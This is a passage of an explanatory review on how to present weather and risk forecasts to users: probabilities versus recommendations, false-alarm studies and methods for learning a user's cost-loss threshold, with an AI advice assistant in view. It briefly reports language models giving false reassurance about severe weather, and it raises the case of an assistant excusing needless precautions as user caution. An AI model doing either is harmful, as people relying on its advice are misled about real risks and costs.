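| Cost 25: take the risk (exception) | 28% | 94% | 68% | 91% |

Recommendations worked better than probabilities when they confirmed the usual choice, but probabilities worked much better when the better choice differed from the usual one. Students who saw both did nearly as well as the better group in each case.

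Bolton and Katok attribute the weakness of recommendations partly to false alarms, meaning forecasts that pointed to a choice that turned out badly. In their statistical model, when the exception was the better choice, each earlier false alarm reduced the odds that a student would choose it by about 5% if the student saw probabilities and about 9% if the student saw only recommendations. People who lose faith in the advice go back to what they would have done anyway, which hurts them only when the advice is to do something else.

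Risk aversion doesn't explain the pattern. If students had found the recommendations too risky, those who saw only recommendations should have taken the recommended risk less often than those who saw probabilities, whatever protection cost. They took it less often when protection cost 25 tokens, but more often when it cost 75.

In a second study, with 118 students and a cost of 75, Bolton and Katok explained how they calculated the recommendation. As in LeClerc's experiment, the explanation didn't significantly improve decisions, though it slightly reduced the damage from false alarms. Showing the probability again made students more likely to pay when that was the better choice, but also somewhat less willing to take the risk when they should have.

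The table counts every wrong choice equally, which probably makes recommendations look better than they are. A student who can see the probability is most likely to go wrong near the threshold, where mistakes cost little. One who rejects a recommendation without knowing the probability may turn down protection against a near-certain loss. The students' choices fit this explanation. When protection cost 75, the risks they took had a higher average chance of loss if they couldn't see the probability.

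These results suggest that a recommendation alone may be enough on a mild night for a grower who usually leaves the heaters off. On the rare night when she should protect the crop, the assistant should also give her the probability.

### The wider research on probabilities

These experiments belong to a large body of research on communicating uncertainty. Ripberger, Bell and colleagues (2020) reviewed 327 studies from weather and other fields in *Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities*, a report for the US weather service. Nearly all the studies that compared probabilities with single-value forecasts found that probabilities led to better decisions, more trust or better understanding. The published version, *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts*, concludes that average people can use probabilities and generally decide better with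 them if forecasters present them well.

The 2020 report cites 15 studies for this finding. Their agreement is impressive, but they are not fully independent, because Joslyn is a named author of at least eight. Ripberger and colleagues also note that participants in experiments on numerical probabilities rarely represent the US population. Reviews in other fields have gaps too. Craig (2025), in *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures*, found that most reviews of risk communication concern health and that they favor studies from North America and Europe.

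Researchers had studied differences between audiences less than any of the other four main topics in Ripberger and colleagues' review. One worry is that people who are bad with numbers would do better with a simple recommendation than with probabilities. In *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, Grounds (2016) tested this in three road-salting experiments, two online with members of the public and one with students. People with better number skills made better decisions, but probabilities didn't seriously harm any group. In the simplest analysis, number skills helped whatever the format, so they may matter more for weighing costs, which an assistant can do for its user, than for understanding the forecast.

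Showing probabilities can also reduce the loss of trust when a forecast turns out wrong. In *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users’ Trust*, participants decided whether to close schools because of snow. Half saw only a predicted depth, while the others also saw the probability of at least six inches, the depth at which closing was worthwhile. Inaccurate forecasts reduced trust in both groups, but less in the group that saw probabilities. That group also made better decisions. Revising a forecast increased trust, perhaps because the change alerted people to the uncertainty. This is encouraging for an assistant that has to tell a grower at 9 p.m. that its 5 p.m. forecast has changed.

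In *Communicating Probability Forecasts*, a review for the UK Met Office, Mylne (2023) also says an advantage of probabilities is that each user can apply their own stakes and appetite for risk. But almost none of the players in LeClerc's game described doing the calculation, even though they had all the figures they needed.

### Mistakes or preferences?

When a player leaves the roads unsalted at a 20% chance of freezing, LeClerc calls the decision a "risk-seeking error." It is an error if the aim is to minimize average cost. But he also suggests that players' thresholds varied because their risk tolerances did. If so, some of these decisions reflected the players' preferences and were not mistakes.

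A 30% threshold is hard to justify by the size of the stakes. A $6,000 penalty in the game was worth at most $6 in cash, too little for a player's wealth to matter.

LeClerc suggests that players gambled because they came to underestimate the chance of a freeze after seeing so many nights without one. If so, they misjudged the probability. This explanation fits better than LeClerc's other suggestion, that players gambled because every option was a loss. Prospect theory gives a threshold of about 14% for these stakes, as it did for the first grower, so it predicts extra caution.

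The payment rule also encouraged gambling. A player who salted every night would finish with exactly $24,000 and earn nothing. If a player reached the last night with $25,000, salting would leave $24,000 and again earn nothing. Not salting would earn a dollar if the roads didn't freeze and nothing if they did, so it was the better choice even at a 90% chance of freezing. A player who had fallen behind had a similar reason to take risks, because further losses might cost no real money.

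Salting every night was an excellent strategy by LeClerc's own measure. On the nights with inaccurate forecasts, the chance of freezing was never below 26%, so salting was always right. On the other nights, it cost only $76 a night more than the best choices. The average shortfall across all nights would have been $38 a night, less than a fifth of any group's average shortfall. In the false-alarm experiment, salting every night could earn a prize in some groups, and LeClerc removed the players who salted every night because they were probably just securing the money. This may also have excluded some players who were cautious.

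Bolton and Katok's game gives better evidence that many of the errors are mistakes rather than preferences about risk. Their benchmark figures imply that the chance of loss was spread evenly from 0% to 100%. On that assumption, when the right threshold for buying protection was a 75% chance of loss, the students who saw probabilities paid for it as often as they would have with a threshold of about 64%. When the right threshold was 25%, they paid as often as they would have with one of about 40%. Risk aversion should lower both thresholds, and a taste for risk should raise both. Prospect theory, with Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, would put them at about 90% and 25%. None of these explains why both thresholds moved toward 50%.

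A simpler explanation is that people don't adjust enough for the cost of protection. This would also explain the road-salting thresholds near 30%, and the American survey in which doubling that cost barely changed people's answers. If this explanation is right, an assistant that copied a user's choices would also copy this mistake. The assistant could instead start from the user's C/L and ask whether they want to be more or less cautious than that ratio implies.

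None of these experiments tested advice fitted to the person receiving it. The experimenters chose the costs and losses, and within each group every player faced the same ones. Roulston and colleagues varied the penalty in their game from night to night, but in the same way for everyone. They explain that cash incentives give players known preferences, so that researchers can study how well people pursue those preferences rather than what people want. Bolton and Katok say in a note that they don't deal with users whose costs and losses differ.

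LeClerc thinks that players may have rejected the recommendations because the 17% threshold reflected someone else's tolerance for risk. To test this, an experimenter could estimate each player's threshold from the first month of decisions. Some players would then get recommendations based on their own threshold, and others would get recommendations based on 17% or on another player's threshold. Half of each group would also see the probability. If players followed the personal recommendations more often, LeClerc would probably be right, although they might also pay more for salt and penalties than players who followed the 17% rule. The experimenter could then show these players how much their threshold had cost and ask whether they wanted to keep it.

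## Field evidence from storm warnings and farmers' forecasts

LeClerc's players gave up on the salting recommendations after a few nights, but ignoring good advice cost them a few dollars at most. Tornado warnings show whether people also stop responding when their lives are at stake. About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning lasts.

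### Casualties and reported actions

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Where the false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more, after allowing for factors such as the tornado's intensity. The study didn't observe how people responded to warnings. They may have ignored them, or places with many false alarms may be more dangerous for some other reason.

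Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015, *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*) telephoned 804 residents of 17 counties within a month of a tornado or tornado warning there and asked what they had done. People were less likely to have acted in counties where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. When that share was ten percentage points higher, the odds of taking any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower.

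An 18% drop in the odds of acting lowers the share of people who act by at most five percentage points. In Roulston and Smith's simplest model, the same rise in the false alarm ratio lowers compliance by 20 percentage points. If Trainor and colleagues are right, false alarms make people less responsive, but the effect is much smaller than in that model.

Even this smaller effect is uncertain. With 17 counties, the false alarm ratio could take at most 17 values, so the 804 interviews provide much less evidence about its effect than 804 independent observations would. The statistical model also left out the tornado's strength, although the events ranged from false alarms to tornadoes rated EF4, the second-highest category. Someone who can see a violent tornado has a reason to shelter whatever the county's false alarm record. Only 11% of the sampled households took part, and nearly a third of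 the respondents were over 65.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect*, found no such effect in online surveys of about 4,000 adults in 12 southeastern states. The false alarm ratio in a respondent's county didn't predict whether that person had acted on a tornado alert. The paper's standard errors imply that a ratio ten points higher could plausibly go with anything from 6% lower to 15% higher odds of acting. That range excludes the 18% drop, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

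The surveys differed in other ways, though. The average respondent in the Southeast lived in a county where almost 90% of tornado warnings had been false, and about 30% lived where every warning had been false. If people stop paying attention at a much lower false alarm rate, a survey of such places would miss the change. Lim and colleagues also relied on memories of a past tornado that may have happened much longer ago than the events in the telephone survey.

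### Actual and perceived false alarms

Neither survey found that people knew how often local warnings were false. Most areas in the telephone survey had false alarm ratios above 50%, but 65% of respondents answered 1 or 2 when asked how frequent false alarms were on a scale from 1 to 10. The southeastern respondents guessed 39% on average, and their guesses had essentially no correlation with the actual ratios.

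This makes the result from the 17 counties harder to explain, because people who don't know the ratio is high can't be ignoring warnings for that reason. Trainor and colleagues suggest that false alarms may still influence behavior even if people misjudge how often they happen. That is possible, since a person can lose the habit of going to the basement without keeping count. But the same result could also appear if the ratio were correlated with some other difference between counties that affects how people respond.

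People also disagree about what a false alarm is. In the telephone survey, 41% of respondents described it as a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen, while 35% described it as a warning without good cause, including lies and mistaken sightings. Another 7% thought of siren tests or malfunctions. Asking people how often false alarms happen may therefore measure their trust in forecasters as much as their experience of forecasters' errors.

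Beliefs about false alarms have no consistent relationship with action either. In the southeastern surveys, people who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to report acting, with the odds about 0.8% higher for each percentage point in the perceived false alarm rate. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* (Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite among 997 residents of Kyushu, Japan, where people who thought flood warnings were often false were less likely to evacuate. *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions* (Matsuda, Kotani and Onishi, 2025) compared otherwise similar people among 419 residents of Chiba, Japan, surveyed about a 2023 tropical storm. It found no significant effect, although a sample that small could miss a modest one.

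In these surveys, false alarms may affect how people respond to warnings, but people's responses may also affect how many false alarms they report. Someone who sheltered for an hour will remember a false alarm that a neighbor who ignored the warning may forget, which would make people who act report more false alarms, as in the Southeast. Distrust of forecasters could make people both report more false alarms and ignore warnings, as in Kyushu.

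Watanabe and colleagues suggest that people misjudge the ratio partly because the authorities issue warnings for a whole municipality, while residents judge them by what happens near their homes. This should make warnings seem less reliable than they are, so it can't explain why Americans think their tornado warnings are more reliable than they are. It would still matter for a personal assistant, because a frost warning for the district can be correct while the first grower's orchard stays above freezing. The assistant should therefore record false alarms for her orchard rather than for the district.

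Lim and colleagues found that respondents mostly felt relief and gratitude after false alarms, and 58% said that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to the next warning. In Kyushu, beliefs about false alarms discouraged evacuation less among people who felt positively about such alarms. Watanabe and colleagues propose replacing the usual Japanese term, a baseball term for a swing and a miss, with the word for a practice swing. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) makes the same point as Mackie, that false alarms generally do little harm if people understand the reason for the warning.

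### Fatigue without false alarms

All these surveys depend on what people say they did. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, instead measured how about 17 million mobile devices moved after more than 3,000 alerts from a smartphone app. According to *Civil Response to Government Alerts Declines During Russian Invasion of Ukraine*, an earlier version of the study, people sought shelter quickly at first but responded less as the war went on. The accuracy of the alerts didn't explain the decline. People responded least after a long state of emergency, and the researchers estimate that a sustained response could have prevented 8% to 15% of the civilian casualties in the later periods.

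Wartime alerts are very different from frost warnings, but the result suggests a problem that better forecasts wouldn't solve. If even accurate alerts wear people out, the first grower could stop paying attention to an assistant that wakes her too often, even with good advice. The assistant might do better to agree on a plan with her in the afternoon and wake her only if the forecast changes enough to alter it.

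Across the field studies, the effect of false alarms on later behavior is uncertain, so an assistant has little reason to raise a user's threshold in advance to protect its own credibility.

### India's monsoon forecasts

Storm warnings give everyone the same instruction, but a 2025 programme in India gave farmers probabilities instead. Farmers there often plant when the monsoon begins, but the first rain can be misleading because a long dry spell may follow and kill the young crop. Farmers who wait too long, however, can expect a smaller harvest.

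India's Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers' Welfare sent 38 million farmers in 13 states weekly forecasts of when the monsoon would start locally. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the forecasting system and the decision theory behind it. The system estimated the probability that lasting rain would begin in each of the next four weeks. It defined the monsoon's start as the first substantial five-day wet spell not followed by a ten-day dry spell within 30 days, because lasting rain is what matters for a newly planted crop.

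The forecasters couldn't observe any farmer's land, irrigation, seed supply, other income or attitude to risk. Aitken and colleagues therefore offer six propositions about what a forecaster should send when the best action depends on facts only the recipient knows.

According to Proposition 1, calibrated probabilities serve every farmer at least as well as a yes/no message made from them. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the rains will stop, and planting now instead of waiting earns a farmer an extra $60 if they continue. If they stop, a farmer with irrigation loses $20 and one without it loses $180. On average, planting now gains the irrigated farmer $36 and costs the farmer without irrigation $12, so a single instruction to plant or to wait would be wrong for one of them. The probability lets each of them choose correctly, and a farmer who prefers the yes/no message can reconstruct it.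 The proof assumes that people use the probability correctly, which many players in the laboratory did not.

To guarantee that farmers who take a forecast at face value won't be worse off on average, Proposition 2 requires the forecast to be calibrated and also to include what they already know. In one region, the historical dates alone give a 9% chance that the monsoon will begin in the week after June 26. But if it hasn't begun by June 26, all the earlier dates are ruled out, and the chance rises to 42%. A farmer who can see that the rains haven't come would be worse informed if he believed the 9%.

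This condition changed the forecasts that India sent. More than a week ahead, the AI weather models alone didn't reliably beat what a farmer could infer from past monsoon dates and the absence of rain. Aitken and colleagues combined two of them, Google's NGCM and ECMWF's AIFS, with a statistical model of farmers' expectations. In tests on 2000–2024, the combination's Brier score was about 15% better than that of the expectations model alone at one week and slightly better at four weeks. In 2025, when the monsoon reached the mainland eight days early and then stalled for more than two weeks, the forecasts scored about 20% better than historical dates.

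### Why profit is a poor measure of advice

The other four propositions concern how to tell whether forecasts help. Proposition 3 shows that an experiment in a single season generally can't measure their average value, however many farmers take part. For example, 10,000 growers with the first grower's costs might all face a 30% chance of the same frost. Half get the forecast and protect their crops, and the rest leave theirs unprotected. If no frost comes, the forecast appears to have cost each recipient $1,000. If frost comes, it appears to have saved each of them $5,000. The average gain is actually $800, which neither outcome would show. Adding growers wouldn't help because they all share one night's weather, so the experiment would need many nights or many regions.

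Proposition 4 is the most important for personal advice. A forecast can make a risk-averse person better off while reducing their average income. With $10,000 and logarithmic utility, the first grower has a threshold of 11.5%, so she never protects her crop if she knows only that frost comes on 10% of nights. If forecasts then separate the nights with a 14% chance of frost from equally common nights with a 6% chance, she protects on the 14% nights. Each time, she spends $1,000 to avoid an average loss of $840. Because she does this on half of all nights, the forecasts lower her income by an average of $80 a night.

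She is still better off, because leaving the crop unprotected on a 14% night is worth the same to her as a certain $8,796, while protecting it leaves her with $9,000. An evaluator who looked only at her accounts would conclude that the forecasts had harmed her. Aitken and colleagues give the example of a farmer who hedges against a dry spell by buying drought-tolerant seed with a lower expected yield.

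So we can't judge advice to people who dislike risk by profit alone. But the same argument could excuse bad advice, because an assistant that kept recommending needless precautions could always say that its user was cautious. Anyone judging the assistant would need separate evidence of how cautious the user is.

### Measuring changed decisions

Aitken and colleagues propose measuring whether farmers change their decisions. If a farmer understands a forecast that meets the conditions of Proposition 2 and changes a decision because of it, the new choice must be better by his own judgment, given what he now knows. Proposition 5 therefore gives a minimum for the number of farmers who benefit. If one week's forecast leads 400 of 1,000 farmers to change their planting plans, then on average at least 400 benefit from the service. The true number may be higher, since others might have changed their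 plans after a different forecast.

Proposition 6 shows that, with perfect measurement, a test based on decisions is at least as good at detecting a benefit as one based on results. In practice, the test based on decisions can be far better. Suppose forecasts raise the share of farmers who buy drought-tolerant seed from 50% to 60%. A trial with about 400 farmers in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If each farmer who switches gains $100 on average, the group's average profit rises by only $10. If profits vary between farmers with a standard deviation of $1,000, a trial would need over 150,000 farmers in each group to have the same chance of detecting that rise.

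The weak point is the assumption that farmers understand the forecast and choose well. In LeClerc's road-salting game, seeing a probability just above the threshold made players less likely to salt, which was the worse choice if they cared about average cost. Persuasive bad advice from an AI assistant also changes decisions, so a change in behavior shows only that the user took notice. Before counting the change as a benefit, an evaluator should also check that the user understood the forecast and would stand by the choice after seeing its likely costs.

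Randomized trials find that forecasts change what farmers do. Aitken and colleagues cite several, including *The value of forecasts* (2024), an experiment in India by Burlig, Jina and colleagues. It found that farmers change their decisions after receiving forecasts of the monsoon's start. This finding was one reason for choosing that event for the 2025 programme. Aitken and colleagues evaluate the accuracy of the programme's forecasts but not farmers' responses to them. India's agriculture ministry reported telephone surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar in which roughly 31% to 52% of farmers said they had adjusted their planting decisions.

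Researchers running a randomized trial of forecasts should ask farmers when they expect the monsoon before giving them the forecast. The same forecast is good news to a farmer who expected a late start and bad news to one who expected an early start. If half the farmers respond by spending $40 more on fertilizer and the other half by spending $40 less, average spending doesn't change, even though every farmer has responded. Likewise, an assistant can't tell whether a forecast should change a user's plans unless it knows what she was already expecting.

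### An adviser that can ask

The case against giving farmers instructions depends on the forecaster not knowing each farmer's circumstances. Aitken and colleagues assume that the forecaster can send probabilities but can't give individual advice. An AI assistant could ask the two farmers in the planting example whether they have irrigation, then tell one to plant and the other to wait. If it knew everything relevant about each farmer, its instruction would match the choice the farmer would make by using the probability perfectly. Proposition 1 would still hold, but the probability would have no advantage over the instruction.

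No assistant will know that much, so it may get the farmer's threshold wrong, but a farmer given the probability may also use it badly. In Bolton and Katok's game, students who should have bought protection once the chance of loss reached 25% behaved as if their threshold were about 40%. By the earlier formula for excess cost, an assistant whose estimate of the threshold was less than 15 percentage points off would have served them better than the probability did. That accuracy doesn't seem hard to reach when the user can state the costs.

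The students in the game saw every relevant cost on the screen, but a farmer may know things the assistant doesn't, such as that one field drains badly or that a brother in the city would send money after a failed harvest. He may not think to mention them, and the assistant may not ask. That is another reason to show him the probability next to the recommendation.

An assistant that asks a farmer about his land and savings can still give dangerous advice if it has no forecast. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026) tested language models on cases in which the US National Weather Service had issued an alert. Without access to the alerts, the models gave false reassurance in 26 of 69 responses, for example by describing calm conditions or saying there was no immediate threat.

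None of these field studies compared giving people probabilities with giving them recommendations fitted to each person. They don't show how much an assistant must learn about a farmer before its recommendation helps him more than the probability alone, or whether he would answer enough questions for the assistant to learn that much.

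## Learning a user's threshold by asking questions

An assistant has to learn a farmer's threshold before he gets tired of answering questions. The number of questions it needs depends on what it asks and on how much he would lose if it got the threshold wrong.

### What to ask

The simplest questions are about C and L. Suppose the assistant knows that a frost would cost a grower $6,000 and asks her what protection costs. If her answer is typically off by $300, her estimated cost–loss ratio is off by 5 percentage points. By the earlier formula, the excess cost is only about $7.50 a night. Factors she leaves out, such as lost sleep or unreliable heaters, may matter more. Dollar figures also don't measure her attitude to risk or her capacity for loss, and some losses, such as a spoiled family holiday, have no obvious price.

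A user's stated threshold combines everything behind the decision in one number, including any misunderstanding of the forecast. *User-oriented forecast system development* (Rodwell, Hammond and colleagues, 2021) gives examples of other details that users could supply with a threshold. In one, a farmer would run a frost fan at a 20% chance of freezing temperatures three days ahead and rates the importance of this at 8 out of 10. In another, an energy user gives a 50% threshold for strong winds but no action, so a forecaster couldn't tell what the user would spend or save.

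Economists often measure attitudes to risk by asking people to choose between gambles. In a multiple price list, a format that Charles Holt and Susan Laury made popular in 2002, each row offers a slightly different choice. For example, each row might offer a choice between a 50% chance of $20 and a sure amount that rises from $0 in the first row to $20 in the last. The row where a person switches to the sure amount shows roughly what the gamble is worth to them.

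Turning that answer into advice about frost requires a theory of how people value money, and different theories can move the threshold in opposite directions. Suppose the first grower switches between $7 and $8, so a gamble that pays $10 on average is worth about $7.50 to her. If she values a gain of x at x raised to some power, that power is about 0.71. In a simple version of prospect theory that uses the same power for losses, her frost threshold is (1/6)^0.71, or 28%, well above her cost–loss ratio of 17%. If the power applies to her total wealth of $10,000 instead, her threshold is 15%. The price list can't show which theory fits her because none of its rows includes a loss.

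Price lists also produce messy answers. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Attitudes in the U.S. Population*, found that people were especially likely to switch at rows that stood out, such as the first, the last or the one at the gamble's midpoint. Measuring loss aversion takes a second list, with gambles that can lose money. In an earlier survey, 37% of people gave answers to the second list that made no sense given their answers to the first, so the researchers couldn't estimate their loss aversion. They could estimate it for 70% of people in the top quarter for cognitive ability but only 50% in the bottom quarter.

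Medical researchers often use a standard gamble, which measures how good an outcome is by the risk a person would take to get something better. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) describes a patient whose condition limits her activities. A new drug would cure her with probability s and otherwise cause a painless death. If a cure scores 1 and death scores 0, the condition's score is the value of s at which she finds taking the drug and living with the condition equally good.

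In the frost decision, the best outcome is spending nothing and keeping the crop, the worst is losing $6,000 of fruit, and paying $1,000 falls in between. Asking a grower whether she would rather pay $1,000 or face a 20% chance of losing $6,000 is therefore a standard gamble. Her threshold is the probability of loss at which her answer changes. Because the question uses her own stakes, the assistant can apply her answer directly to the frost decision, without any theory.

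The standard gamble has problems too. Chajewska and colleagues report that the result depends on whether the interviewer lowers the probability gradually, alternates between high and low values or repeatedly halves the range. The interviewer is trying to find the point where the person considers the options equally good, but people make the most mistakes near that point. In medicine, where a decision can have dozens of possible outcomes, repeating the process for each one makes the interview very long.

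Questionnaires avoid gambles. One widely used set has 30 questions about risky activities, such as moving to a city far from one's family, each answered on a seven-point scale. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) tested whether these answers predict the advice people want. In the study, 254 people filled in the questionnaire, completed three price lists and wrote about two risky dilemmas in their own lives. They then compared a bold and a cautious reply to each dilemma, both written by language models. People with higher questionnaire scores tended to prefer the bolder advice, but the price lists didn't predict which advice people preferred.

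The price lists offered prizes of at most $10, so they may have been a poor test of how people feel about changing careers. But questionnaires have a more basic limitation, because a score of 4.5 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any probability of frost. An assistant could use the score to adjust an estimate based on C and L, but not to replace that estimate.

Fish and colleagues also tested whether language models can infer how cautious a person is without asking. They compared 29 models' replies to the dilemmas with the questionnaire scores of the people who wrote the dilemmas. For each extra point on the seven-point scale, the models recommended the riskier option about 3 percentage points more often, a difference that was not statistically significant. Apparently, either people reveal little about their attitude to risk when they describe a problem, or models make little use of what they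 reveal.

### Choosing each question from the answers so far

Adaptive Bayesian elicitation is a way to learn a threshold from a few questions. The assistant begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to each threshold the user might have. It also needs a model of how often people with a given threshold answer a question wrongly. It then works out which question would improve its advice the most on average, asks it, and updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule:

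P(threshold | answer) ∝ P(answer | threshold) × P(threshold)

The ∝ sign means the assistant rescales the results to add up to 1. It repeats the process until no remaining question is worth the user's time.

Suppose a grower would lose $6,000 in a frost, forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and her threshold θ is equally likely to lie anywhere in that range. Using a threshold t for her advice has an excess cost of L(t − θ)²/2. Averaged over everything θ might be, this is lowest when t is the mean of the assistant's probabilities for θ, and it then equals

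L × Var(θ)/2

where Var(θ) is the variance of those probabilities. An even spread from 0 to 1 has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1/12. Without asking anything, the assistant should therefore use a 50% threshold, at an expected excess cost of L/24, or $250 a night.

Now the assistant asks whether she would protect her crop at a 50% chance of frost. If she says yes, her threshold is below 50%, and the assistant uses 25%. If she says no, the assistant uses 75%. Either answer halves the range, which cuts the variance to a quarter and the excess cost to $62.50. A second question, at 25% or 75%, cuts the excess cost to about $16, and a third cuts it to about $4.

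These figures also show when to stop asking. The first question saves $187.50 a night, the second $47, the third $12 and the fourth $3. If answering each question takes $5 worth of the grower's time and she has only one decision to make, the assistant should stop after three. If it will use the same threshold for 30 nights, the sixth question still saves about $5.50 over those nights, so six questions are worth asking.

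A better prior can replace some of the questions. An assistant that already knew her threshold was between 0 and 25% would start with an expected excess cost of $16, the same as after two perfect answers. The few real cost–loss ratios that Richardson collected all fall in that range, so a prior spread evenly from 0 to 1 probably understates what an assistant knows at the start.

### What wrong answers do

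People sometimes press the wrong button, misread a question or change their minds. The table shows the expected excess cost per night if each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. The assistant treats every answer as correct under simple halving, but allows for errors under the Bayesian method.

| Questions asked | No errors | 10% errors, simple halving | 10% errors, Bayesian method |
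|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $250 | $250 | $250 |
| 1 | $62.50 | $137.50 | $130 |
| 2 | $16 | $87 | $79 |
| 3 | $4 | $65 | $52 |

Errors make every question less useful. With simple halving, a wrong answer also permanently rules out the true threshold, so the excess cost never falls below about $46, however many questions the assistant asks. Chapman and colleagues likewise note that one early mistake can spoil the estimate in economists' methods that narrow a range step by step.

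Suppose the first grower, whose threshold is 17%, mistakenly says that she wouldn't protect at 50%. With simple halving, the assistant can never use a threshold below 50%, which costs her at least $333 a night. With the Bayesian method, the assistant uses 70% at first but still assigns a 10% probability to her threshold being below 50%.

The best second question is then at about 69%. If she answers correctly that she would protect, the probability that her threshold is below 50% rises to 20%. The best third question is the 50% one again, and a correct answer this time raises that probability to 69%. Repeating a question may annoy her, but here it is the quickest way to find the mistake.

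A constant 10% error rate is unrealistic, because the first grower is much less likely to make a mistake at 50% than at 18%. The method also assumes that errors are independent. If she misreads the forecast, asking again will only make the assistant more confident in the wrong answer.

### Asking what could change the decision

Chajewska and colleagues chose questions by their value of information, which is how much the user's answer is expected to improve the decision. These can differ from the questions that would tell an assistant the most about the user in general.

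Suppose the grower needs advice only for tonight, when the chance of frost is 30%. With possible thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the assistant would tell her not to protect. Asking whether her threshold is below 50% is worth $150. If it is, the average of her possible thresholds falls to 25%, below the chance of frost, and the assistant would change its advice. Asking whether her threshold is below 30% is worth $270, because either answer settles whether she should protect. Chajewska and colleagues prove that a question is always most valuable when it asks about a point where two plans are equally good, which here is tonight's 30% chance of frost.

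For a single night, though, asking that question amounts to having the grower make the decision herself. An assistant is more useful if it can apply her answers to later nights, or if the decision has too many possible outcomes for her to weigh at once.

Chajewska and colleagues studied a decision of the second kind, in which pregnant women chose whether to be tested for chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome. Both available tests raised the risk of miscarriage, and the more accurate one raised it more. Doctors commonly recommended testing to every woman over 35, but the right choice depended heavily on how each woman felt about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome.

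The model had 108 possible outcomes, which 51 women had scored in an earlier study. The researchers built the prior from four-fifths of the women's scores and tested the method on the remaining women, repeating this until every woman had been in a test group. The program stopped asking questions once the expected loss from a wrong recommendation fell below a set limit. With a looser limit, it needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the woman's age, and the average loss was 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a stricter limit, it needed 5.9 to 9.0 questions, and the average loss was at most 0.015.

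The questions were also fairly easy. The probability in the first question was on average 0.41 away from the point where the woman would have found the two options equally good, so most answers should have been clear. But the program took its answers from the women's recorded scores and treated them as exact. Real interviews would have included mistakes and so would probably have needed more questions.

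This method looks only one question ahead. In *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, Boutilier (2002) gives an example where this leads an assistant to ask nothing. A user likes two neighboring outcomes out of six arranged in a ring, but the assistant doesn't know which two. It can choose a safe option worth about 0.75, or a gamble between two neighbors, which is worth about 0.95 if they are the right pair. One answer can narrow the possibilities to two pairs at best. Gambling on one of those would be worth about 0.73 on average, less than the safe option, so no single question appears to have any value. Two or three questions would find the right pair.

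Insurance could create the same problem. Learning that a grower has a policy may not change the advice unless the assistant also learns that the policy covers frost, so an assistant that values each question separately might never ask about insurance.

Boutilier solves this by planning the whole conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model for making a series of decisions without seeing the true state, which here is the user's preferences. At each step, the assistant can ask a question, which carries a penalty and may get a wrong answer, or make a recommendation and stop. The value of asking is the expected value of continuing in the best way after each possible answer, minus the penalty for the question.

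Computing this exactly is very hard, so Boutilier used an approximation and did most of the computation before the conversation began. Choosing a question then took a few hundredths of a second. In his simulations, the program generally asked few questions, but it often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions because the approximation was too rough. For a single threshold, looking one question ahead is probably good enough, since almost any answer narrows the range of possible thresholds.

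### Doing without a prior

When an assistant has no good basis for a prior, it can use minimax regret, which doesn't require one. A recommendation's regret is how much worse it is for the user than the best recommendation would have been. The assistant picks the recommendation whose largest possible regret is smallest.

If the first grower's threshold could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, the assistant should again use 50%. The largest possible excess cost is then $750 a night, three times the average in the Bayesian example. One correct answer cuts it to $187.50. If she says that protection costs between $600 and $1,800, her ratio is between 10% and 30%, and a 20% threshold limits the excess cost to $30 a night.

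*Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* (Wang and Boutilier) compares several ways of choosing standard gambles to reduce the largest regret with as few questions as possible. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues) applies the same criterion to products with many possible configurations, where users want different things and not every combination is feasible.

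Because minimax regret avoids a prior, it also ignores what the assistant knows about other growers. If 99% of them had thresholds below 12%, the assistant would still start at 50% to guard against the rare exception. And when each answer rules out part of the range, a wrong answer does as much harm as it does in simple halving. Minimax regret is more useful for handling a rough estimate of cost than for handling a long series of yes-or-no answers.

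### DOSE

Chapman and colleagues developed DOSE (Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation) to measure people's attitudes to risk and loss in surveys. Each question is a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely results. Some gambles let people only win money, while others let them win or lose it, with a sure amount of zero as the alternative.

DOSE estimates a person's loss aversion, how quickly the value of money flattens out for them, and how consistently they choose. A person picks the better of two options with probability

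1 / (1 + e^(−μd))

where d is how much better the option is and μ measures consistency. Mistakes are therefore common when the options are nearly equal and rare when one is much better. As an illustration, measure d in dollars and suppose the first grower's μ is 0.002. At a 20% chance of frost, protecting is $200 better on average, and she chooses it 60% of the time. At 50%, it is $2,000 better, and she chooses it 98% of the time.

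After each answer, DOSE updates its probabilities and selects the question expected to change them the most. Chapman and colleagues first tested it on 120 students who had each made 140 choices in earlier experiments. Twenty questions selected by DOSE were about as informative as 50 in random order. They then simulated 10,000 people whose true attitudes they knew and compared DOSE with two standard methods. One used price lists, and the other had each person pick one of six gambles from a lottery menu.

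| Method | Average error in risk aversion | Average error in loss aversion |
|---|---|---|
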